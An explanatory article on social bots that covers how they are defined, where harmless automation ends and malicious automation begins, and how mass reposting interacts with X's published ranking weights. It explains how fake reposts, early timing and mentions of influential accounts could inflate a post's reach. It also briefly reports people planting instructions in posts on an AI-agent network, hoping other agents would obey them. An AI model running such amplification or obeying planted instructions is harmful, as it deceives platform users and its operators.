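# Social bots: what they are, how mass reposting works, and what large language models change

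## What is a social bot?

A social bot is a social media account that software operates, wholly or in part. The software may post, like, follow, reply or send private messages, and the account can look much like any other to other users. Some social bots disclose that they are bots and do useful work, such as posting earthquake alerts. Others pose as people, sometimes in large groups, to make a product, a politician or a rumour look more popular than it is. Most of the early research on social bots concerns Twitter, which became X in 2023. Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018) say in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* that this is because Twitter let outsiders collect its data and Facebook largely did not.

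"Bot" is short for "software robot". Before social media existed, programmers used the word for programs that hold conversations, for crawlers that copy web pages for search engines, and for computers that criminals had taken over with malware. People still confuse the different meanings. Articles on social media manipulation sometimes cite the estimate that bots produce more than half of all web traffic, but Gorwa and Guilbeault point out that the "bots" in that estimate are crawlers and similar programs, which don't interact directly with social media users.

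### The parts of a bot

Other users see a social bot as an account with a name, a picture, a short biography and a list of followers. A program runs the account and needs some way to act on the platform. It can use the application programming interface (API), a channel that the platform opens to other people's software. The program sends a coded request with a key that proves which account it acts for, and the platform publishes the post as though someone had typed it. The program can also avoid the API by automating a web browser. It loads the ordinary website, finds the buttons on the page and simulates clicks, so the platform receives what looks like a visit from a person. In 2018 most of the Twitter bots on sale appeared to rely on the API, according to Gorwa and Guilbeault, who concluded that tighter limits on it would remove many of them.

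The account also needs software that determines what it does and when. A scripted bot runs on fixed rules or templates. An earthquake account, for example, may need only one rule, which tells it to fill a template with the place and strength of a tremor and post it whenever a seismological service lists one above magnitude 5. An LLM-driven bot gets its text from a large language model (LLM), an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. Sometimes the model also chooses the bot's actions, such as which post to answer.

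The operator is the person or organisation that controls the bot. One operator may run a single account as a hobby or many thousands as a business, and can usually also post by hand.

### Reposts, engagement and feeds

Users of a social platform read other people's posts in a feed, a scrolling list. The simplest kind of feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Most large platforms now use a recommendation algorithm instead, which is software that chooses and orders the posts each user sees, often including posts by strangers. It chooses largely based on engagement, meaning the likes, reposts, replies, clicks and viewing time that a post receives.

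A repost (a retweet, on the former Twitter) shares another account's post with one's own followers. It also adds one to a public count that people tend to read as a sign of approval. That count is easy to inflate. *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (2019) describes how one controller can use several accounts to generate posts quickly and make a topic trend, and how the apparent popularity misleads people and distorts engagement-based ranking.

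*The Foundations of Cyber Social Agents* (Ng, 2026), a doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, treats the algorithm as an element of social media separate from users, content and interactions. Users and operators control most of what happens in those three, but the platform controls the algorithm, and everyone else adapts to it. Operators can design posts to suit the algorithm, and when the platform changes it, the content and the accounts that post can also change dramatically.

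Operators' aims have changed over the years. The first social bots were spam profiles on MySpace and early Twitter that spread advertisements and links to malware. Follower bots appeared around the same time. *The Rise of Social Bots* (Ferrara, Varol and colleagues, 2014) describes how a team at Texas A&M University caught thousands of them in 2011 by setting up Twitter accounts that posted only gibberish. No person had a reason to read these accounts, but the bots were following accounts at random to widen their own circles. In 2010 a small network of political bots smeared a candidate in a Massachusetts special election, and a year later bots in Russia clogged the hashtags that activists were using to discuss the presidential election. Most bots of that decade posted prepared messages or copied other users' posts, and could not hold a conversation. Language models removed that limit. In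 March 2026 Reddit announced new labels for bots, while what Social Media Today called a "rising flood" of AI-powered profiles was joining its discussions.

### Three definitions

There is no agreed definition of a social bot. Ng and Carley (2025), in *What is a Social Media Bot?*, collected eighteen definitions from the academic literature and six from companies and government agencies. All of them include automation, but they have little else in common. In a 2022 definition, software controls the account "rather than human users", while in one from 2023, software governs the account and humans control it "at the backend".

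Much later work starts from the definition by Ferrara and colleagues, in which a social bot is a program that creates posts and deals with people on social media without human help, while "trying to emulate and possibly alter their behavior". This definition treats the bot as the program rather than the account, so when one program runs a thousand accounts, it is unclear whether to count one bot or a thousand. Read strictly, it also excludes a fake follower that never posts, because a bot must both produce content and interact with humans. The definition's last clause is the distinctive one, and it requires a bot to try to imitate humans but not necessarily to influence them.

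An earthquake account that announces itself as automated does not imitate anyone, so by this wording it is not a social bot. Yet the same article lists simple news feeds and companies' automatic customer-service replies as examples of benign social bots. The definition is narrower than its own examples, and later writers loosened it. *Social Bots* (2017) calls it "slightly too tight" and extends the idea from social media to all online media. *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* describes a social bot as an account under the complete or partial control of algorithms, "often posing as, or imitating, humans". The word "often" makes imitation common but not required.

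Ng and Carley drop it altogether. They begin with what a social platform consists of (users, content and relationships) and define a bot by what it does to each. It is "an automated account" that carries out "a series of mechanics", their word for the actions a platform allows. A bot may create, distribute or collect content. It may also form relationships, by following, mentioning or reposting someone, or dissolve them, for instance by posting so much abuse that people leave a community. Any one of these actions is enough, so the silent fake follower, the account that only reposts and the earthquake account are all bots.

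Ng and Carley leave imitation out of their definition because a bot is automated whether or not its programmer built it to mimic people. They leave out malice because the same technology serves good and bad ends, and the use "warrants separate treatment". The word "collect" in their definition is awkward because it leads them to count crawlers that download posts in bulk as bots, but a crawler may have no account, which is the definition's first requirement. Gorwa and Guilbeault exclude crawlers because crawlers do not interact with users, which seems the better choice for anyone interested in what bots do to public discussion.

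Platforms define bots for a different purpose, to decide what to permit and what to label. X's *About automated account labels* describes automated accounts, "often referred to as 'bots'", as those that "perform programmed actions through the X API". This definition doesn't require imitation or malice either, and X's examples are disaster warning systems and bots that find vaccine appointments. But it covers only accounts that use the API. X's *Automation rules*, which the company updated in April 2026, forbid developers to automate the website itself and threaten permanent suspension for it. A bot that poses as a person and controls a browser therefore falls outside X's definition of an automated account, even though the rules are meant to stop such accounts.

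Elsewhere in its developer documentation, X defines a bot even more narrowly, as a "programmatic X account" with no password and no login. Only software can act through such an account, and it carries a label with its owner's name. These definitions adequately describe bots that obey the rules, but a researcher who adopted them would miss most of the bots that people worry about.

### Automation, identity, coordination and intent

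Much of the disagreement about what counts as a social bot comes from using one term for four properties that vary independently: how much of the account's activity is automated, whether its identity is false, whether it coordinates with other accounts, and what its operator wants.

A sockpuppet is an account under a false identity. Gorwa and Guilbeault would reserve the word for accounts run by hand, but other researchers also apply it to automated ones. The wider use is more convenient, since the false identity is what makes an account a sockpuppet. Paid human trolls post under invented names for an employer. The best known employer is the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company outside St Petersburg that reportedly housed hundreds of them. Journalists in the United States and Britain called its accounts "Russian bots" and "Russian trolls" interchangeably, and in Poland some people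 use "bot" and "troll" for any manipulation, with or without software.

A cyborg account is one that a person and a program run together. Researchers have used the term since at least 2010 but have not settled how much automation or human involvement an account needs to count as a cyborg. In computer security, a botnet is a network of hijacked computers, sometimes hundreds of thousands of them. On social media, the word means a group of bot accounts under common control. These accounts can divide the work. Ng and Carley describe core bots that write posts in political discussions on Twitter and an outer ring that reposts them.

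Intent is the hardest of the four to establish, because outsiders see only what an account does. It is also hard to infer from the software. Researchers designed a system of bots to help activists in Latin America organise against corruption, but Gorwa and Guilbeault observe that the features that make bots useful for political organising also make them useful to a foreign government.

| | Automation | False identity | Coordination | Intent |
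|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted bot | Full, by fixed rules | Possible | Possible | Anything from public service to fraud |
| Sockpuppet | None, some or full | Always | Possible | Usually to hide who is speaking |
| Paid human troll | None | Usually | Usually, through the employer | To promote the employer's line |
| Cyborg account | Partial | Possible | Possible | Open |
| Botnet | Full or partial | Common, not necessary | Always | Open, often to inflate popularity |
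| Web crawler | Full | None; it may have no account | Not needed | To collect pages or posts |

Public worry is mostly about false identity, coordination and hostile intent. Strictly speaking, "bot" names only automation.

### Hard cases

Definitions of a bot disagree about someone who writes ten posts on Sunday evening and has a scheduling tool publish them through the week. Under Ferrara and colleagues' definition she is not a bot, because she wrote the posts and nothing produced content automatically. Under X's definition, read literally, she may be one, because the tool performs programmed actions through the API. Ng and Carley reserve "cyborg" for people who use a bot to help them create or collect content in bulk, which hardly describes ten posts. Gorwa and Guilbeault raise this case, along with news organisations whose accounts post automatically under occasional human supervision,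 and leave both open because there is no threshold for how much automation makes an account a bot. Any such threshold would probably have to be set by convention.

The reverse case is a person who asks a chatbot for a reply and pastes it in. Software wrote the text, but a person read the conversation, chose to answer and posted the reply. None of the three definitions clearly covers this account, because the account is not automated. Reddit makes the same distinction. PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) describes Reddit's new "[App]" label, which is for accounts that use automation in permitted ways. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the label tells users they are dealing with "a machine, not a person". Writing posts with AI is not against Reddit's policies, according to a TechCrunch report in Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements*.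 Readers of the reply may not be able to tell the difference. The person pasting replies differs from an LLM-driven bot mainly in volume, since a person has to be present for every reply. Someone who pastes fast enough may still look like a bot to Reddit, because the signals it checks include how quickly an account tries to write or post.

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools that let it carry out a series of actions with little supervision. Suppose a user asks one to look after her account, under her real name, and it answers her followers while she sleeps. The identity is genuine and the owner has agreed, but the account may be almost entirely automated. Ng and Carley's definition clearly includes this account. Ferrara and colleagues' definition probably does too, because the agent emulates a particular person, the account's owner.

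X allows software to post from a real person's account under certain conditions. Its automation rules require the developer to describe the automated actions, get the user's express agreement to them and stop as soon as the user asks. Logging an app in to the account does not count as consent. Automatic replies written by AI also need X's written approval in advance. X tells developers that even an approved reply bot may not impersonate humans, but it is unclear how this applies to software that speaks in a real person's name with permission. The rules forbid agents that work by clicking through the website, even if the user consents. Even before large language models, some users volunteered their own profiles for political automation during the 2017 British general election.

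In a click farm, low-paid workers like, upvote and share whatever a client pays for. This has the same effect on a post's counts as a botnet, but all three definitions exclude the workers' accounts because their activity isn't automated. Clients are paying partly for that human activity. Gorwa and Guilbeault note that the workers behave enough like ordinary users to get past spam filters and bot detectors. They would presumably also pass the test X introduced in October 2026 to check whether humans run suspect profiles (Hutchinson 2026, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*).

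### The working definition

From here on, a social bot is a social media account on which software carries out some or all of the actions. This is close to Ng and Carley's definition but leaves out crawlers. It covers the agent that posts for a consenting user, but not the person who pastes in AI-written replies, the click-farm worker, or a sockpuppet that someone runs by hand. Including partly automated accounts has the drawback that the woman with the scheduling tool counts too, as a very mild cyborg account. But if the definition required full automation, an operator could escape it by typing one post a week.

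Because this definition is so wide, calling an account a bot is not an accusation, and a count of bots measures how many accounts are automated, not how many are deceptive. Keeping the term neutral also matters politically. Gorwa and Guilbeault warned that by 2018 governments had begun to label dissidents as "bots" and "trolls", and that platform companies with a vague enough definition could remove almost any account whose politics they disliked.

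## When is automation harmless, and when is it malicious?

Many bots are useful or funny, and their followers know what to expect. The simplest, like the earthquake account, post each new entry from a public data source. Some report storms or transit delays, and one, Turbovax, posted COVID-19 vaccine appointments in New York to 160,000 followers. Twitter's *The secret world of good bots* (2021) describes several more. Andrei Taraschuk, a software engineer, created about 500 bots that post works of art. Art bots like his posted nearly 250,000 works a month. Hannah Kolbeck's Alt Text Reminder sent its followers a private message whenever they posted an image without a description for people who use screen readers.

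Other bots mainly amuse people or help with chores. Engadget's *Twitter's new rules require labels for 'high-quality' bots* (2020) mentions one that reminded its followers every hour to drink water or go outside. Another, @everyword, posted the words of the English language, one every half hour, for seven years. On Reddit, volunteer moderators have long relied on Automod, a program that applies their communities' rules to new posts. Reddit is now moving that enforcement to tools that include Rules Hub, which uses large language models to check whether a post fits a rule's intent. More than 700 communities had tested Rules Hub by August 2026, according to The Next Web (2026).

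Platforms can easily lose harmless bots. Many joke accounts closed after June 2023, when Twitter began to charge $100 a month for basic access to its API. Taraschuk's art bots all disappeared overnight around the time of the 2016 US election, when people associated automation with election interference. A platform therefore needs a way to distinguish harmless bots like his from the ones it wants to remove.

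### Five tests for malice

Whether an account is labeled as automated doesn't determine whether it is harmful. One Twitter bot replied in the voice of the film character to anyone who wrote "Beetlejuice, beetlejuice, beetlejuice." It would have harmed nobody even if its profile hadn't said it was automated. A clearly labeled bot, however, can still insult a journalist under everything she posts.

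Disclosure can also hurt the operator if it names them. Kolbeck gave the example of Editing the Gray Lady, a bot that posted whenever *The New York Times* changed a headline or part of an article. She worried that naming the developer of such a prominent account could expose them to harassment.

A test based on false identity would catch most sockpuppets, but also a dissident who criticises her government under an invented name. Her pseudonym hides who she is without giving readers a false reason to believe her. If she claimed to be a doctor at a hospital where she had never worked and reported deaths there, readers would be trusting her report because of the false claim. The distinction isn't perfectly clear, because she may also have to lie about her city to stay safe, but it is better than treating every pseudonym as a fraud.

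Hidden coordination is suspicious because it can make one operator look like a crowd. But protesters who agree in a private chat to post at noon are also coordinating out of sight, and they mean what they post. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) concede in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that it is hard to tell malicious AI coordination from genuine grassroots activity, which often comes in bursts. Checking for hidden coordination would also miss the labelled bot that insults the journalist, because that bot works alone.

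Another option is to judge automation by whether its content is false or abusive, but this test would miss some malicious bots and flag some that aren't malicious. Suppose an operator uses 1,000 fake accounts to repost an accurate report that a mayor took a bribe. The posts would pass the test because they are true, yet they mislead readers into believing that 1,000 people thought the story worth sharing. An earthquake bot that passed on a false alarm from its data source would fail.

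That leaves intent, which is closest to what "malicious" means. In *Inauthentic Behavior Report*, Gleicher, then head of security policy at Facebook (now Meta), describes operators around the world who posted about US political and social issues to draw people to websites full of advertisements or merchandise. Their activity could look like a political influence operation, but they wanted money. Even if investigators could know an operator's intentions, an operator who meant well would still have deceived users.

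### How X and Reddit draw the line

X sets most of its automation rules by type of action. A bot may post weather data or jokes, and may repost other accounts, but not in bulk. It is not allowed to like posts or to post automatically about trending topics. It may reply only to users who have asked for a reply or clearly shown that they want one. It may reply only once per interaction, and it must stop when they tell it to.

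These rules also forbid some harmless bots. X's examples of forbidden behavior include replies triggered by keyword searches alone, so the Beetlejuice bot would break the rules today. One of Kolbeck's bots would probably break them too, because it publicly reminded the newspaper *The Oregonian* to describe its images. By her account, the newspaper came to do so in at least 75% of its tweets. But X can enforce a ban on uninvited replies without deciding which ones are funny or helpful. In February 2026, it went further and restricted automated replies through most of its API plans, after what PiunikaWeb (2026) describes as a flood of low-quality bot and AI replies. It still allowed other automated posts.

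To comply, bots must also carry an "Automated" label, name their operator in the biography and link to an account that a person manages. Operators switch the label on themselves, so it mainly identifies bots whose operators are willing to be identified. When Twitter introduced these labels, its researcher Oliver Stewart stressed that they were not endorsements.

X's separate policy on identity and coordination, *Authenticity* (2025), permits pseudonymous accounts but forbids "manufactured identities" that deceive or disrupt. One person may run up to ten accounts for different purposes, such as tracking objects in space over different cities, but may not use several accounts to boost the same post or hashtag. People may coordinate "authentically" for or against a cause. As written, the policy therefore allows the dissident and the protesters but not the 1,000 accounts sharing the true story.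 Taraschuk's 500 art bots would exceed the limit of ten unless X made an exception.

Reddit's March 2026 rules focus on whether there is a person behind an account. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* describes two versions of the new label for automated accounts, one for apps built on Reddit's developer platform and one for other permitted bots. Reddit removes around 100,000 accounts a day, and it may ask an account that looks automated to confirm that a person is behind it. According to an announcement quoted in Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*, the aim is to confirm that there is a person, "not who that person is".

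This protects the dissident's name but does little against a sockpuppet run by hand, because a person really is behind the account. It can also mislabel people. PPC Land gives the example of a moderator who writes all her own comments but uses a script for repetitive chores, and whose account could still get the bot label. Reddit suggests keeping separate accounts for automation and personal use.

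### Why Meta judges behaviour

Meta's best-known rule in this area forbids coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which the company defines on its security page as coordinated efforts to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, with fake accounts at the centre. The rule hardly concerns automation, so it can cover paid trolls typing by hand but does not cover honest weather bots.

The detailed rule has changed several times, according to the change log in Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior*. An early version required several accounts or pages working together, with fake accounts central to the operation. A later one added that the operators must primarily seek to manipulate public debate. The current version drops that condition and requires that false identities be central and that the operators use "adversarial methods" to avoid detection or to look authentic. Read literally, the rule could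 now cover a sophisticated network that only sells something, although the security page still refers to public debate.

Meta's current list of forbidden deceptions is also shorter. Earlier versions explicitly banned using fake accounts to mislead people about how popular a post was. The current one includes deception about the identity or origin of an audience or of whoever an account represents, but not about popularity. Meta may deal with inflated counts under other policies.

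Meta applies these rules regardless of "content or ideology". Gleicher's practical reason was that some of what deceptive networks post breaks no rule, so the company has to act on the deception. Meta could therefore remove the 1,000 accounts spreading the true story about the mayor without taking a position on the mayor, and it can treat left-wing and right-wing networks alike. Schroeder and colleagues also recommend focusing on behaviour to detect AI swarms, which are large groups of AI-controlled accounts that coordinate and adapt, because this spares platforms the role of "central arbiter of truth". They add that professional fact-checkers have been remarkably accurate and consistent, so the case for judging behaviour doesn't depend on truth being impossible to establish.

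However, the approach has a large gap. It doesn't cover a politician who lies to millions of followers from his own account, or real people who organise under their own names to harass someone, because neither is fake or covertly coordinated. In 2021, Facebook moved to close part of this gap by extending its methods against fake networks to real accounts that coordinate to break its other rules, as Robertson reported in *Facebook will treat coordinated rule breakers using real accounts like troll farms*. But some of those rules are about content, so Meta can avoid ruling on content only where the deception is harmful enough on its own.

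### Volunteers, correction bots and research bots

A campaign's volunteers might ask a language model to write their posts, then publish them from their own accounts. The volunteers are real people who hold the opinions they post, and campaigns handed out scripts long before AI. If they paste the text in themselves, their accounts aren't even bots, and on Meta's platforms there is no false identity to object to. The practice becomes a problem if the model invents experience for them ("as a nurse, I've seen...") or if each volunteer runs five accounts. Readers used to be able to recognize a shared script by its identical wording, but AI can paraphrase it so that twenty posts seem to come from twenty people who reached the same view independently.

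There is a good argument for allowing such tools. Schroeder and colleagues suggest, without measuring the effect, that personal AI with clear disclosure and no impersonation might broaden civic participation by helping people who lack time or fluency in the language. A recent immigrant, for example, could use it to object to a school closure when she would otherwise have stayed silent. The benefit also depends on volume, because a hundred comments from one person would bury other people's.

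Bots that correct people are harder to classify as harmless or malicious. Two journalists made a bot, @DroptheIBot, that replied to posts containing the phrase "illegal immigrant" by suggesting other terms. Some recipients might have found it educational, while others would have felt scolded by a machine. X now bans automated replies triggered by keywords, which rules out such bots and would also rule out an unsolicited fact-checking bot, even a perfectly accurate one. X's rules could allow a fact-checking bot that replies only when users call on it, but it would need X's approval if AI writes the replies.

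Schroeder and colleagues consider a more ambitious version, in which defensive AI agents publish clearly labelled responses to manipulation campaigns. They call this "perhaps the most perilous countermeasure", because a government could use the same agents to suppress dissent or help incumbents. They would accept it only with independent oversight and criteria that the public can audit. Here a label is necessary but doesn't make the bots harmless, because their effect depends on who controls them and how many there are.

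Researchers sometimes run bots covertly because people behave differently when they know they are being studied. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users symbolic awards from accounts that appeared to be either humans or bots, to see how the recipients responded. Any deception there was mild, since the worst outcome for a recipient was probably an unearned compliment. In a more serious case, Ho (2025) reported that University of Zurich researchers secretly used AI bots to study persuasion on a Reddit forum. Both teams wanted knowledge, so the difference between them is how much their deception could affect what people believed.

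### Networks where the accounts are openly AI

Chirper and Moltbook are social networks for AI accounts. Chirper, which resembles X, launched in April 2023 and had more than 45,000 accounts within months, according to *Are you in a Masquerade* (2023). A person writes a short description of a character, and a language model then runs the account. The site repeatedly prompts each agent to choose from a list of actions, such as posting, replying, following or searching the web (*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, 2026). Moltbook, which looks more like Reddit, reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February 2026, but *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found only about 185,000 active agents in its data.

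An agent on Chirper interacts only with other agents, so it falls outside Ferrara and colleagues' definition, though it is a bot under any definition that requires only automation. It can have an invented biography without deceiving anyone, because every visitor knows that the accounts are automated. If its operator ran the same model on Reddit with a human biography, the account would be deceptive.

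On Moltbook, people posed as AI agents, the reverse of the usual impersonation. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that an unsecured database made this possible, and that some of these people staged the site's most famous posts, including one that seemed to call on agents to invent a secret language. Readers who took that post as evidence of what AI agents do on their own were misled by a person posing as one.

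Abuse also occurred on a site where the accounts were openly AI. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes people who got around the site's checks to run spam campaigns and to plant instructions in posts, hoping other agents would obey them. It also found that the agents were not fully autonomous, because their operators' configuration files largely determined what they discussed and how they communicated. A harmful post therefore doesn't show that an agent decided to do harm.

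### Combining the tests

Whether automation is harmless depends on disclosure, identity, coordination and effect together. Hidden automation is a problem when people would have responded differently had they known about it. A false identity does harm when readers rely on it, and coordination does harm when it makes one operator look like many independent people. Effect matters too, because even a completely honest account can make someone's life miserable. Intent helps decide how much to blame the operator, but it is a poor way to sort accounts into harmless and malicious.

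| Case | Disclosure | Identity | Coordination | Effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled joke bot | No | Obvious character | None | Amusement, some annoyance | Harmless |
| Labelled bot that insults a journalist | Yes | Honest | None | Harassment | Malicious |
| 1,000 fake accounts sharing a true story | No | False | Hidden | False impression of support | Malicious |
| Pseudonymous dissident | Nothing automated to disclose | Name withheld | None | Speech that would otherwise be unsafe | Harmless |
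| Volunteers posting AI-written text | Often no | Real | Through the campaign | More voices, or more repetition | Harmless without invented experience or extra accounts |
| Uninvited correction bot | Yes | Honest | None | Correction or pestering | Depends on volume and on who controls it |
| Covert research bot that argues | No | False | Common operator | May change beliefs without consent | Deceptive, even with good motives |
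| AI agent on Chirper | Yes, by the site | Openly invented | Usually none | Little outside the site | Harmless |
| Person posing as an agent on Moltbook | Hides the human | False | Not needed | Misleads people about AI | Deceptive, though not automated |

The volunteers are the hardest case to judge, because people outside the campaign can't easily tell whether the nurse in a post exists or how many accounts each volunteer has.

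## How does mass reposting make a post more visible?

In the earlier example, an operator has 1,000 fake accounts repost a true story about a mayor's bribe. The accounts can add 1,000 to the post's public repost count within minutes, but that alone doesn't show the story to anyone. A stranger will see it only if the platform's software picks it for her feed or she finds it another way, such as through a list of trending topics.

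On X, a user would probably see a mass-reposted post in For You, the default feed. When she opens the feed, the software gathers a few thousand candidate posts from accounts she follows and accounts she doesn't. It discards duplicates and posts she has already seen. A model then predicts how she would react to each remaining post, and a formula turns the predictions into a score. X selects 50 posts, runs safety checks on them and shows her 35. These figures come from JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, in which a blogger used AI to help read the code that X published in August 2026.

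X applies stricter safety checks to posts by strangers, and 26 of the checks don't apply if the user follows the author. X can therefore leave a suspected spam post visible to the author's followers but keep it out of everyone else's recommendations. If a bot operator's accounts follow one another, all of them may be able to see the post while no stranger can.

### Four routes from a repost to a reader

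Most simply, a repost can appear in the feeds of the bots' own followers. In a chronological feed, those followers will see it if they scroll far enough. In For You, it is only one more candidate, and JOPR found that X multiplies a repost's score by 0.75 even when the viewer follows the account that reposted it. If the operator's 1,000 accounts have only each other as followers, their reposts reach no people this way. If each account has 20 human followers, the reposts could reach up to 20,000 people, or fewer if some follow several of the bots.

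Trending lists can reach people who follow none of the bots. They show everyone in a country or city which topics and hashtags are popular, and they generally rank a sudden rise above a steady total, since otherwise the same topics would lead every day. A thousand accounts are therefore more likely to get the mayor's name onto the list by posting it within ten minutes than by posting it over a week. But the list promotes the topic, not the operator's post, which still has to stand out among everything else people are writing about the mayor.

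Automated reposts can also raise a post's score in the recommendation algorithm, if the algorithm treats them as a sign that people will like the post. This could make the post far more visible than direct delivery does, because the algorithm can show it to any user of the platform. It also depends most on whether the platform recognises the reposts as fake.

The last route is social proof, which influences people directly. Someone who would hesitate to share an accusation against a mayor after three reposts may feel safer sharing it after 1,003. This can happen even if the recommendation algorithm ignores every bot, as long as the platform still includes their reposts in the public count.

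### The ranking formula

Recommendation algorithms that rank by engagement generally use some version of this formula:

S = Σₖ (wₖ × pₖ)

S is the score of one post for one viewer, and k stands for an action that the viewer might take, such as liking, replying or reposting. The platform's model predicts pₖ, the probability that this viewer will take action k if she sees the post. The platform chooses the weight wₖ, which is negative for unwelcome actions such as reporting a post. The software multiplies each probability by its weight and adds up the results, as Σₖ indicates. Posts with higher scores appear higher in the feed.

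Like X, TikTok uses a formula to rank posts. *What Makes TikTok Tick* gives a simplified version from a press report, with terms for likes, comments, plays and playing time. Meta's *Ranking and Content* describes Facebook's feed in less detail. Facebook gathers the posts a user could see and uses thousands of signals, including what the user has liked and shared, to predict which will interest them.

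Because the formula is a sum, a high probability for one action can make up for a low probability for another. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, argue that this favours posts that attract quick reactions. People can repost with one click, often without reading, while a reply takes some thought. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 algorithm and simulated the spread of posts from the 2024 US election. Changing the weights did little to reduce the exposure of posts that linked to low-credibility sites, and sometimes increased it. Holding back a post until the model predicted enough replies and quotes helped more. The study covers unreliable sources rather than bots, but bulk reposting also relies on the reaction that takes the least effort.

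### What X has published

Twitter first released its recommendation code on 31 March 2023. Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that no major platform had published its engagement formula before. Twitter adjusted the formula's weights often and stored them separately from the code, but it published them alongside it. A reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. The release left out the trained models that made the predictions, and Messing called it "highly redacted" in *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*.

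The 2023 code also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by four for viewers who followed them and by two for those who didn't. An operator could in principle have bought that advantage for his bots. A higher score could move a post above others, but it didn't necessarily bring two or four times as many views, because views also depended on how people responded. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found that these multipliers no longer run in the September 2025 version. The ranking model still receives the verification status of a post's author, but the code doesn't show how much difference it makes.

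In January 2026, X published a rewritten system that uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, to predict each user's reactions from their past activity. *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, from heise online, pointed out that the weights were missing. In May, X (2026) added trained model files and a version of the system that outsiders can run.

The weights followed on 13 August 2026, in the current release. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian security news report whose title means "Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like", lists them:

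| Predicted action by the viewer | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Quote the post with a comment | 5 |
| Send it by private message | 5 |
| Copy the link to share it | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Mark as "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

Suppose, to use invented probabilities, the model predicts a 4% chance that a viewer will like the mayor story, a 1% chance that she will repost it and a 0.5% chance that she will reply. These add 0.02, 0.01 and 0.025 to the story's score, for a total of 0.055. A one-in-10,000 chance that she will report the post subtracts 0.0234 and leaves 0.0316. If the bots' activity led the model to double her predicted chance of reposting, the score would rise by nearly a third, to 0.0416. X would then multiply the score by 0.75 because she doesn't follow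 the author.

### From fake reposts to higher predictions

The weights multiply probabilities, not counts, so a weight of 1 for reposts doesn't mean that each bot repost adds one point to the score. Soon after the August release, people claimed that one report cancels 468 likes, because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. X added a note the next day to explain how the weights work. The weight for reports is so large because a like is, on average, more than 1,000 times as likely as a report.

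The 1,000 reposts must therefore change what the model predicts for real viewers. In 2023 they could do this fairly directly, since the model used several thousand inputs, including records of past engagement. If posts with many early reposts had usually gone on to do well, a model trained on those records would predict the same for the mayor story. It is less clear how much a post's existing repost count affects the current model.

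The model learns from users' past behaviour, so if bot activity remains in the training data, the model may also learn patterns that no human audience produced. JOPR raises this possibility for coordinated reports, and it presumably applies to reposts too.

Bots might also help a post become a candidate. X finds posts by strangers partly by modeling users' interests and interactions. If accounts that behave like the city's local news readers repost the mayor story, its models may predict that other local news readers would want to see it. The models are much less likely to connect the story with real people if the bots only repost one another's posts. Antipov reports a similar limit on mass complaints. According to X's comments in its code, a negative reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave like the person who reacted.

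### What remains undisclosed

The published code isn't enough to calculate how much 1,000 bot reposts would increase a post's visibility, mainly because it doesn't show how much X reduces the influence of suspected fake engagement. X might ignore a suspicious repost, give it less influence, or count it until it suspends the account. Neither Antipov nor JOPR describes a rule for this in the August code.

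When ranking posts, X counts a negative reaction only if the person came across the post in the home feed. If members of a chat group open a link to a post and report it together, their reports shouldn't have the same effect as reports from people who saw it in their home feeds. A similar rule for reposts would stop many simple bots, because a program that reposts through the API doesn't need to load a feed. But Antipov reports the rule only for negative reactions.

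Bekavac and Mayer examined the September 2025 code and found 13 places where it depended on something X hadn't released. For example, the code included a filter that could remove posts labeled as spam, but X's language model, Grok, assigned the label, and X published neither Grok's instructions nor the definition of spam. The August 2026 release added some of the missing parts, including the weights and code for assessing spam and abuse. X has a reason to keep some details secret. Bekavac and Mayer acknowledge that publishing all of its moderation rules would help coordinated accounts evade them.

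Outsiders also can't confirm that X runs exactly the code it publishes, and X can use different settings for different groups of users in an experiment. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reports that X is testing a page called "Under the Hood" that tells users whether its systems have labeled their account or posts. The page should help honest users who wonder why their audience has disappeared, but it might also show a bot operator which of his accounts X has labeled, although the test began with a random selection of accounts at least a year old.

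### Timing, mentions and bots that follow one another

Reposts are most useful to an operator soon after publication. Antipov reports that X removes posts older than 48 hours before ranking, while JOPR found that the age limit depends on which source X draws a post from. Under either account, a person who sees the mayor story in its first hour has much longer to pass it on than someone who sees it the next evening. Early reposts also help with trending lists and shorten the time the story shows a repost count of zero.

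If an author has fewer than 1,000 followers and a new post has had fewer than 1,000 views, X's software may move the post up to around 15th or 16th place in a feed. A small account may therefore get a first human audience without any bots. If X counts bot views towards the 1,000, an operator who has all his accounts view the post could make it ineligible for this boost.

Operators also have bots mention influential accounts, hoping one will repost the story. If a journalist with 200,000 followers reposts it, it may reach more people than the whole botnet could. Her followers also see that she shared it, and they have some reason to trust her judgment. But she may not notice the mention. Mentioning her is also risky on X, because uninvited automated replies break the rules and she may report the bots.

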